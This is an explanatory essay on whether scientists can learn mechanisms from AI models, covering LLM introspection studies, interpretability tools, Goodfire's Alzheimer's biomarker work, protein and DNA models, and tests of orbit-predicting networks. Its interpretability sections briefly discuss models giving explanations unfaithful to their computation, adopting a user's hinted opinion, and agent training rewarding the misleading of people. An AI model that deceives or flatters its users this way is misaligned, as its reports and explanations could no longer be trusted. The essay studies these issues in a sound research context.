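A model that recites an answer may still have access to its own states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine self-report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before putting it into words. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but a model can learn to produce that sentence without inspecting any internal state.

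Ordinary conversation cannot test these requirements, because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey therefore put a known concept into the model. For bread, for example, he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that stands for bread. He added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the word, and then named the concept correctly.

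Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 concepts, with the best choice of layer and strength. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing injected. The injected patterns also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which counts against a general bias towards agreeing. But the successful answers often added details about how the thought "felt" that nobody can check.

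Lederman and Mahowald (2026) dispute what the successes involve. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong guess of the other model, Llama 3.1 405B, at 21.3%.

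If the models could identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "flour" or "toast" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On this view, correct guesses occur because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. The detection is also unreliable. At one setting where Qwen seemed to detect injections well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands.

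Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content in a smaller Qwen model. By default, it reported only 0.3% of injections. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts was present, about a third of the 3.2 bits needed to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being more inclined to say it.

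Both sides' results give a biologist reason not to accept a model's "why" without checking it. The experiments asked about a single familiar word that researchers had made unusually prominent, whereas explaining a prediction about a protein would mean reporting which of many ordinary quantities mattered and how they combined. Changing the wording of the prompt alone also raised one model's detection rate from almost zero to 40%.

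### What can get into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) helps to explain why some states are easier to report than others. It introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of the model producing that word, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to find which words the activations make more likely in general, rather than which words the model was about to write in a particular text.

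Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects a pattern for it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the pattern played a part in the reasoning. If the model gave "spiders have eight legs" as its reason in this case, it would be describing a step it had actually taken.

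The model can put only a small part of a concept's representation into words this way. The part that the lens picks out typically accounts for 6–7% of the representation's variance. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of, for instance, a sport, and then replaced part of that sport's representation with the matching part of another's. When they replaced only the part the lens picks out, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest.

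The model also uses the other 93%. In one experiment, it continued a passage whose lines all had roughly the same length, and it broke its own lines in about the right place. It must have tracked the length to do this, yet the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, its output was 46 characters, and the lens showed numbers in the forties. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with its counterpart in the sixties. This changed the answer to 65, but the same replacement did not move the line breaks when the model was continuing the passage. The pattern held across 11 passages. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

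A model's correct answer can therefore come from a different process than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The model gave the line length correctly because the question led it to represent the number in a form it could report. That doesn't show that it could describe how it determines where to break a line.

The finding also bears on the dispute about injected thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues planted patterns from the lens in the user's question and started the model's answer with a claim to have detected something. The model then named the planted concept in most trials, without saying the word earlier. So Sonnet 4.5 can report content, at least when it is already in a form close to words. Lederman and Mahowald tested other models with patterns made differently, and most of each pattern may lie outside the part that reaches words.

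The lens can only detect concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it probably misses some of what a model can report. A related but larger problem for science is that if a model predicts well by tracking a quantity people have never named, there may be no word for that quantity to use in an answer.

### Can an unfaithful answer still teach science?

A hypothesis can be true regardless of what produced it. DeepSeek-R1's account of how people choose between products was a claim about people, not about R1's own computation, and Binz and colleagues tested it as one. Claude's account of carrying the 1 misdescribed Claude's own computation, but a child could still learn from it how to add any two numbers.

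Unfaithfulness does remove one reason to believe the answer. People question a predictive model because it predicts better than their theories do, and they hope its explanation will tell them what makes its predictions accurate. If the explanation has no connection to the computation, the model's thousands of correct predictions are no evidence for it. The biologist should then treat it like a suggestion from a well-read colleague who has never seen the data, which may still be worth testing.

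Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, measure what such suggestions are worth without asking where they came from. A language model explains why a planned change to an experiment should affect the result. A second call to a language model then forecasts the result under three conditions: with a description of the experiment alone, with the description and the explanation, and with the description and an explanation written for a different case. Once the result is in, the explanation earns credit if it made the forecast more accurate. In symbols, if R is the average error in each condition, the two gains are

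R(description) − R(own explanation) and R(other explanation) − R(own explanation).

The first is positive if the explanation helps at all. The second is positive only if the explanation helps because it fits this particular case, not because any explanation would have helped.

They applied the method to 336 cases, all computer experiments that changed how a small predictive model learned. In 72 of them, the small model predicted whether molecules would be active in toxicity tests, and the forecaster had to predict how much a change would alter the small model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the forecaster's average error on these 72 cases for two versions of DeepSeek V4 that received the same explanations.

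| What the forecaster saw | Error, V4 Pro | Error, V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0206 | 0.0182 |
| Description and own explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| Description and another case's explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0201 |

Across all 336 cases, Ning and colleagues could not confirm that explanations made forecasts more accurate than descriptions alone. With V4 Pro, explanations made almost no difference, and with V4 Flash, forecasts were slightly worse with them. But in one secondary comparison, on a set of artificial tasks, forecasts were more accurate with a case's own explanation than with one written for a different change.

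The explanations still made V4 Pro's forecasts more consistent. When it forecast the same toxicity result twice, the gap between its two answers shrank by 64.5% if it had seen the case's own explanation and by 59.1% if it had seen another case's. The numerical targets in the explanations may have drawn both forecasts towards the same value. Agreement between forecasts was therefore not a reliable sign that the explanation was right.

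To test whether the forecaster used the content of the explanations it read, the researchers wrote their own for 40 tasks. In these tasks, the change helped if the data followed a curve but not if they followed a straight line. An explanation that gave the true shape of the data cut the average error from 6.39 to 3.80 percentage points, while a false one raised it to 8.15. So a language model can use a good explanation and be misled by a wrong one. However, the true explanation nearly gave away the answer, so the test shows only that the forecaster responds to a strong clue.

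The negative result is limited in other ways. In the toxicity experiments, the "other" explanation came from a nearly identical case, with the same planned change but a different random sample of data, so it would be expected to work about as well, as it did. The explanations and the forecasts also came from the same family of models, so the forecaster may have been able to work out most of an explanation from the description alone. A person who knew less might have learned something from it. None of the experiments involved living cells or real molecules in a laboratory. Still, the results put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model's fluent explanations improve predictions.

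### Explanation by conversation

A conversation can at least keep each answer small. Readers do worse when an explanation contains more than they need, and only they know what they need, so someone writing an explanation in advance has to guess. In a conversation, a biologist can ask which gene mattered most, then what would happen if gene 9 were also off, and then whether the same holds in cells without gene 15. They can also ask for less detail, or for an unfamiliar term to be put in simpler words.

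If the language model makes up each answer from its training text, a conversation only spreads the recited material over several replies. It is better to use a separate model for the predictions and have the language system query it. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind. One component interprets the user's question, another runs the operations needed to explain the predictor, and a conversational interface connects them to the user. In the gene example, such a system would turn "Would it still grow without gene 9?" into a query, run it on the growth predictor and put the result into a sentence.

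The answer then doesn't depend on introspection. "The prediction stays the same without gene 9" is true of the predictor if the system interpreted the question and reported the output correctly, and anyone can repeat the query to check. In effect, the user is doing incremental querying in plain English, with the same drawbacks. The system may need thousands of queries to find an interaction that nobody thought to ask about, and a correct answer about the predictor may still be wrong about the cell.

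In Slack and colleagues' evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures measure opinions of the tool, and people can prefer a conversation without being better able to predict what the model will do with the next patient.

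In a conversation, the user's beliefs can also influence the model's explanation. One of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test was the user's opinion about the right answer. A biologist who asks "Is it because of gene 9?" gives the same sort of hint. Some newer models seldom adopt a user's mistaken opinion on exam questions, but those questions have known answers, while the reason for a prediction is usually unknown. One precaution is to ask an open question first. Another is to suggest a rival explanation in a separate conversation and see whether the model agrees with that too.

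Running real queries prevents a system from making up the result a user wants, but a leading question can still determine which query it runs. A biologist who suspects that gene 9 matters might ask about it in a cell where gene 15 is off. The predictor would correctly show that the cell's growth depends on gene 9. A colleague who thinks gene 9 is irrelevant could ask about a cell with every gene on, and would get an equally correct answer that seems to show gene 9 has no effect on growth.

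## What does looking inside the model add?

Someone who has a model's parameters can study them directly instead of relying on its predictions or its words. Suppose the 20-gene cell grows for only one combination of genes, the rule that can take 1,048,575 queries to find. A network could store this rule in a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each gene's setting (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. The weight would be +1 for each gene that must be on and −1 for each gene that must be off. If seven genes must be on, the right combination scores 7, every other combination scores 6 or less, and a threshold of 6.5 separates them. A biologist who found that neuron could read the rule from its 20 weights without making a query.

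A neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, and the network may spread one concept over many neurons. Researchers who look inside models therefore spend much of their effort looking for better units to study than neurons.

### Microscope AI

Chris Olah has suggested making such inspection the main use of a model. People would train a model to predict, study what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this idea, called microscope AI, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after long discussions with Olah. Olah called the account accurate, but added that the idea owed much to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen and that Nick Cammarata had named it.

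Olah uses Google Translate to show how a microscope differs from an oracle. People normally use it as an oracle, for its translations. If they could use it as a microscope, they would have access to everything about languages that is implicit in its parameters, and a linguist could learn from it without having it translate anything.

The argument for safety is that a microscope is an alternative to an agent, an AI system that acts in the world by itself. Training an agent rewards outputs for their effects, and misleading people is one way to produce an effect. A predictor that people only inspect needs no power to act, and people decide what to do with the knowledge. But how it was trained still matters, because people can also inspect a system that learned by acting. The knowledge could also be dangerous if misused.

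Hubinger asks whether microscopes could ever compete with agents, since an agent can act without waiting for a person to understand anything. Olah mostly agrees that they could not, and puts more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before release. This objection matters less to a scientist who wants an explanation and is willing to wait for it.

Olah also expects very capable models to be harder to interpret. According to Hubinger, Olah thinks that simple models are easy to interpret, but that somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. The concepts become clearer as models approach human performance. For instance, Olah had found that the image classifier InceptionV1 was more interpretable than the less capable AlexNet. He guesses that beyond human performance, the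 concepts will stay clear but become alien to people.

Unfamiliar concepts are part of what attracts scientists to looking inside a model, because biologists can't learn a new concept from a model that uses only the ones they already have. Olah hopes that people could learn them with enough effort. Hubinger suggests that AI assistance might help people follow them, although someone who can follow a concept only with a machine's help has not yet understood it.

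### From activations to a hypothesis

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's activations. Suppose the cell follows its original rule and grows when gene 4 and either gene 9 or gene 15 are on. A biologist suspects that the network represents whether the cell has a working enzyme. They run a few thousand cells through the network and save each cell's activations from one layer as a list of numbers x. They label each cell 1 if gene 9 or gene 15 is on and 0 if neither is. They then look for weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b high for cells labelled 1 and low for the rest. If the same w and b also separate the two groups in cells they held back, the layer contains the information.

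However, the network may not use that information. Someone could probably read the setting of gene 6 from an early layer because it is one of the inputs, even though it has no effect on growth. The review *From conservation scores to language models* gives a similar warning about protein models. In one set of models, up to 63% of the strongest attention weights connect amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The models have clearly learned something related to structure, but this does not prove that their predictions depend on it.

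A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features with few active at once, needs no such list. In the notation of *ProtSAE* (2025), which applies the method to proteins, it turns the activations x into features z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A second step rebuilds the activations from the features:

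x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the W and b terms to bring x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero. *PairSAE* (2026), which studies models that predict how molecules fold together, describes this as learning a dictionary in which each feature has its own direction and the activations are a sum of a few of these directions.

The limit on active features matters because a layer can store more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.74) could consist of 2 units of the second concept alone, or of 1, 3 and 1 units of the three concepts, which add up to the same pair of numbers. A sparse autoencoder favours the version with one active feature. This method assumes that few concepts apply to any one input, which may not hold for every model.

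Next, the researcher needs to know which features affect the prediction. Attribution divides the credit for an output among the features. A common method multiplies each feature's activity by the slope, which is how fast the output changes as the feature changes. If a feature has an activity of 2 and raising it by 0.1 raises the growth score by 0.03, the slope is 0.3 and the feature gets a credit of 0.6. The slope holds only for small changes, so changing the feature and rerunning the model is safer.

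Changing a feature inside the network can reveal a backup gene that switching off one gene at a time misses. If the network has a feature for a working enzyme, setting that feature to zero would change the prediction to no growth. The biologist could then look for the genes that activate the feature and would find that genes 9 and 15 do the same job.

The last step is distillation, or fitting a simpler model or formula to reproduce the larger one's behavior. If a rule that uses only gene 4 and the enzyme feature matches the network's predictions on new cells, the biologist has a short hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

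A person still has to work out what a feature means. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates understanding a model's structure from connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject. It argues that a discovery needs both, and that having only the first is fairly common. For example, physicists can display what a layer of an image network responds to without being able to relate it to any physical quantity.

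### A clue to Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the fullest example of these steps in medicine. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, examined Pleiades, a foundation model with 7 billion parameters built by the company Prima Mente.

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, some from dying cells. Many carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control gene activity. Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing a DNA letter or a methyl group. It then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the model's activations, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had the disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The classifier combines the fragments from each of several hundred regions of the genome, then combines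 the regions into one prediction per person. According to Goodfire, it performs about as well as leading tests based on proteins in the blood.

Goodfire first used probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes recovered a DNA fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. The diagnoses could therefore have depended on length, methylation or both. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, so Goodfire expected methylation to matter most.

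It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used attribution to find the features that contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

Fragment length has a plausible biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it when the cell breaks down. The stretch around one spool is 147 letters long, or 167 with the linking piece. When Goodfire plotted the activations in three dimensions, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and the company concluded that Pleiades represents some lengths, including these two, with special precision. This part of the evidence is hard to assess because Goodfire writes in one place that the curve bends least at 167 letters and in another that it bends most there.

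To test the idea, Goodfire built a much simpler classifier. It started with 2,478 candidates: seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions. Goodfire then drew 100 random samples from the 81 people and kept the candidates that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. The classifier is a sum of the eleven that remained, with fixed weights. Goodfire calls this distillation, but it chose the measures for how well they separated patients from healthy people. The result is therefore stronger evidence that fragment length carries information about the disease than that the simple classifier works as Pleiades does.

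Goodfire tested the classifier on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. It reports the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If 12 of the 25 had the disease, for instance, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. The table gives Goodfire's results for simple classifiers that used different kinds of information.

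| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the true figure for fragment length could be barely better than guessing or close to perfect. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap substantially, so the test does not firmly establish that length is the better guide. There were about 30 candidate measures for every person in the training group, so some will separate the groups by chance. Resampling the same 81 people reduces this risk but cannot remove it, and the second group, which is the more important check, is small.

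Goodfire acknowledges the main limitations, which are that the sample is small and comes from a narrow population, and that interpretability shows what drives a model's predictions but not whether those things reflect the disease. For instance, fragment length might depend on how a clinic stored the blood, and patients' samples may have been handled differently from the others. The classifier did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. A quirk of the Alzheimer's samples could produce the same result, but it would have to be present in both studies.

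This is also a company's account of its own product. Goodfire's website describes the same work in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a "customer story" that advertises its platform. Goodfire wrote that validation in larger groups was under way, but gave no results. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that a clinical study called SANDBOX is using Pleiades at 15 sites in the UK to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Success there would support the model as a whole, which may use much more than fragment length. The conference paper *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* also focuses on how well Pleiades performs. The public evidence for fragment length still seems to come only from those 25 people.

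Looking inside the model helped mainly by directing researchers to fragment length. Fragment length is easy to measure, and cancer researchers already use it, so anyone could have tested it for Alzheimer's without an AI model. According to Goodfire, nobody had done so systematically. The company calls this use of interpretability "hypothesis triage", which is a fair description. The result is a candidate for a blood test, but it does not yet explain what the disease does to the DNA fragments.

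### Mostly known biology

Researchers have examined protein language models more thoroughly. These models learn from amino-acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of one such model, ESM-2, to describe each layer with about 10,000 features instead of its 320 neurons. Far more features than neurons matched a biological concept, such as a type of binding site. Changing a feature at some positions in a protein also changed the model's predictions at unaltered positions, which is better evidence that the model uses the feature than a match with a biological concept.

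*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert protein descriptions. In the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, the features matched 233 concepts, or 48.9%. In the 8-million-parameter version, they matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. This fits Olah's expectation that concepts become clearer as models improve. But the test covers only concepts biologists have already named, so it cannot show whether the larger model has also learned others.

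The way researchers label features makes new concepts easy to miss. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active for each amino acid, on a protein model with 6 billion parameters. A system built on the language model GPT-5 described every feature and sorted them into 14 categories, including 2,984 features for places where other molecules bind, 3,096 for structural patterns and 1,189 for catalysis (speeding up chemical reactions). A feature that fits no existing category still gets a description in familiar terms. ProtSAE goes further by using existing labels while training the autoencoder. This should make features easier to name, but it may also steer them towards what biologists already know.

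Comparisons with known labels can still lead to new facts. If a feature is active on nearly every known binding site of some type, and also on a protein with no such label, the database may be missing a label for that protein. InterPLM suggests missing labels in this way. Finding one adds a fact about a single protein but does not require a new concept.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to a new hypothesis. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and engineers want to know what keeps them intact when heated. Experts had to work out by hand what the model's features meant. Some features linked to high stability matched known causes, such as chemical bonds that hold parts of the chain together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. Biologists can test whether these amino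 acids matter by replacing them and measuring the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

Results are similar for Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025 with collaborators including Goodfire. Its training data come from all the main branches of life, and its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports a feature that marks the boundaries between the protein-coding and non-coding parts of a gene. The training data did not label these boundaries, so the model must have learned the pattern from the DNA sequences alone. Biologists already knew about the boundaries, though. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a website for exploring the model's features, displays those that correspond to known concepts and ranks them by how accurately each identifies its concept.

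One of the best-known Evo 2 features responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome. In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested it on 80 bacterial genomes that contain 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active at the prophages and almost nowhere else, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier they trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool about 0.79. The feature did well for something that no one had trained to find prophages, but its uneven results show that a few tidy examples on a website can make a feature look more dependable than it is.

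The same researchers also checked 305 unlabelled regions that at least two DNA models had classified as viral. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak signs of a virus or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. These findings came from the models' predictions and required people to review each region by hand.

### Recovering the law of gravity

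In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted a complete scientific law from a network. They trained it on 30 years of NASA's records of the positions and velocities of 31 bodies in the solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), and kept three more years for testing. They did not give it the bodies' masses.

The network treats each body as a point and considers all 465 pairs. For each pair, a small network inside the larger one takes the distance and direction between the two bodies, along with one adjustable number for each body, and returns an interaction. The larger network adds up the interactions on each body and divides by that body's number, v:

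acceleration = (sum of interactions) / v

This is Newton's second law with v in place of mass. Training adjusted both the small network and the 31 numbers until the accelerations matched the records, with an average error of about 0.2%. These small errors built up, so the predicted orbits began to drift from the real ones after several months.

The researchers then distilled the small network into a formula. They recorded its inputs and outputs for 500 cases and ran symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas for one that is both accurate and short. The search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance was

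F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where M₁ and M₂ are the learned masses, **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. Dividing an arrow of length r by r³ leaves a force that weakens with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law.

The network reduced a problem about 31 bodies to one about a single pair. Searching for a formula directly in the raw orbits would have taken far longer, because a symbolic search has to try formulas one after another, while a network can improve by small adjustments.

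The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were about as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula also applies outside the solar system, where the network has no training data. People can use it without the model, for example to see that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

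The remaining errors in the masses were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as small moons. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so the data also reveal little about their masses. A body's own orbit does not help determine its mass, because the mass appears on both sides of the equation of motion and cancels. Better tools for reading the network would not have helped, since the orbits contained too little information for it to learn those masses well.

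The correct answer was already known, so this was a test of the method. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that an earlier version had already found a new formula, which predicts how concentrated dark matter is at one place from the mass of nearby structures. The data came from a detailed simulation, so the formula describes the simulated universe, not necessarily the real one.

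Lemos and colleagues stress how much physics they had supplied. They built Newton's second law into the network, along with his third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They randomly rotated the data during training so that the network would treat all directions alike, and they chose coordinates and units that suited the problem. They still had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance, which is the central part of the law but a much smaller problem than the one Newton faced.

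Because of the network's design, Lemos and colleagues also knew before training which component would hold the force, whereas Goodfire had to search Pleiades for features and then work out what they meant. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which introduced the approach, points out that parts of such a network correspond to force and to the addition of forces. The method therefore suits fields where scientists already know what kind of parts a system has and how they combine. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer without these built-in parts on orbits. It predicted the orbits well but did not yield Newton's law.

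## Has the model learned the mechanism behind its predictions?

The network that recovered the law of gravity started with Newton's other laws built in. Most predictive models have no such laws built in, and a person can learn a mechanism by questioning a model only if the model has learned something like that mechanism in training. Accurate predictions are weak evidence that it has. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the rule that each one follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The rule doesn't explain why the orbits are ellipses, and it applies only to orbits. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also cover tides and falling stones.

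### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained only to predict orbits would learn Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the weak pull of the planets on one another. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

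Vafa and colleagues gave the model new tasks to find out what it had learned. A learner with only a few examples of a task has to fill in the rest, and the way it tends to do so is called its inductive bias. A physicist would use masses, distances and velocities, and a model that had learned Newton's mechanics should do the same. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it does not read a quantity from the model's activations as other probes do.

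In the 20-gene example, a cell's state consists of whether it has the transporter (gene 4) and whether it has a working enzyme (gene 9 or 15). A biologist could apply the test to a growth model as follows.

1. Invent a property that depends only on the state, by tossing a coin for each of the four possible states. Perhaps cells with an enzyme but no transporter "glow" and the others do not.
2. Take a copy of the trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, on 100 cells labelled as glowing or not.
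3. Record the copy's predictions for other cells.
4. Repeat this 100 times, each time with a fresh copy and new coin tosses.
5. Compare pairs of cells across all the copies.

A cell with only genes 4 and 9 on is in the same state as a cell with only genes 4 and 15 on. If the model has learned the mechanism, each copy should give these two cells the same answer. Cells in different states should often get different answers. The biologist needs both comparisons, because a model that predicted "glows" for every cell would pass the first and fail the second.

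An orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on simple functions of these quantities. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

This test is harder than it looks because a light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so nobody could work out the mass from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version. They trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and gave it the right output at two points on each orbit before it had to predict the rest. Its predictions were still poor.

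They then fine-tuned the model to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system. Given the true force at 1% of the points, it predicted the remaining forces badly. A very simple method did well with the same labels, using access to the true state and only the two most similar labelled points for each prediction.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including

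F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

The first of these does not even include the distance. The search found Newton's law all five times when it used predictions from the simple method that had the true state.

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but that may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and a search that must return a short formula will return one even if none fits. The differences between the formulas are good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law, but they don't show that the model contains five different laws.

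Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. The models had been trained on a great deal of physics and could presumably state Newton's law, so a model that can state a law correctly may not apply it.

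### Enough of the board to play

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Almost every move the networks predicted was legal, which suggests that they kept track of the board. They did much worse on the inductive bias probe. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.56 to 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.61 to 0.80 for telling different boards apart.

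The networks also learned a simpler problem, in which a walker on a short line steps left, steps right or stays put. They did well on the probe when the line had two or three positions, but worse as it grew longer. With five positions, every network still predicted only legal steps, but the transformer's scores on the two measures, 0.48 and 0.68, were the lowest of the five networks.

Many different Othello boards allow the same next moves, and the networks seem to have learned a shortcut that treats such boards as alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. All five networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both.

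A growth model could take a similar shortcut. Cells without a transporter and cells without an enzyme both fail to grow, so a model trained only to predict growth doesn't need to distinguish them. A biologist who looked inside the model for a representation of the enzyme might find none, even if every prediction was correct.

Still, the networks had learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to report which colour had more discs. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

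### What the bins did to the map

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to the form of its data. Transformers usually work with a fixed vocabulary, so Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a word. Each word starts training with a random list of numbers, so bin 3,500 is at first no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the model has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours.

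Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to measure how well the model had learned the bins' positions. The fit between the bins' learned numbers and their true positions had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The learned map was roughly right across the whole solar system but poor within any small region, so a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, which is hard to compute from such a map. They concede that the model might contain a better map in a form that a linear probe would miss.

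They then ran smaller experiments with a point that swings back and forth along a line. The error in the map roughly followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of positions in the training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes each position less precise.

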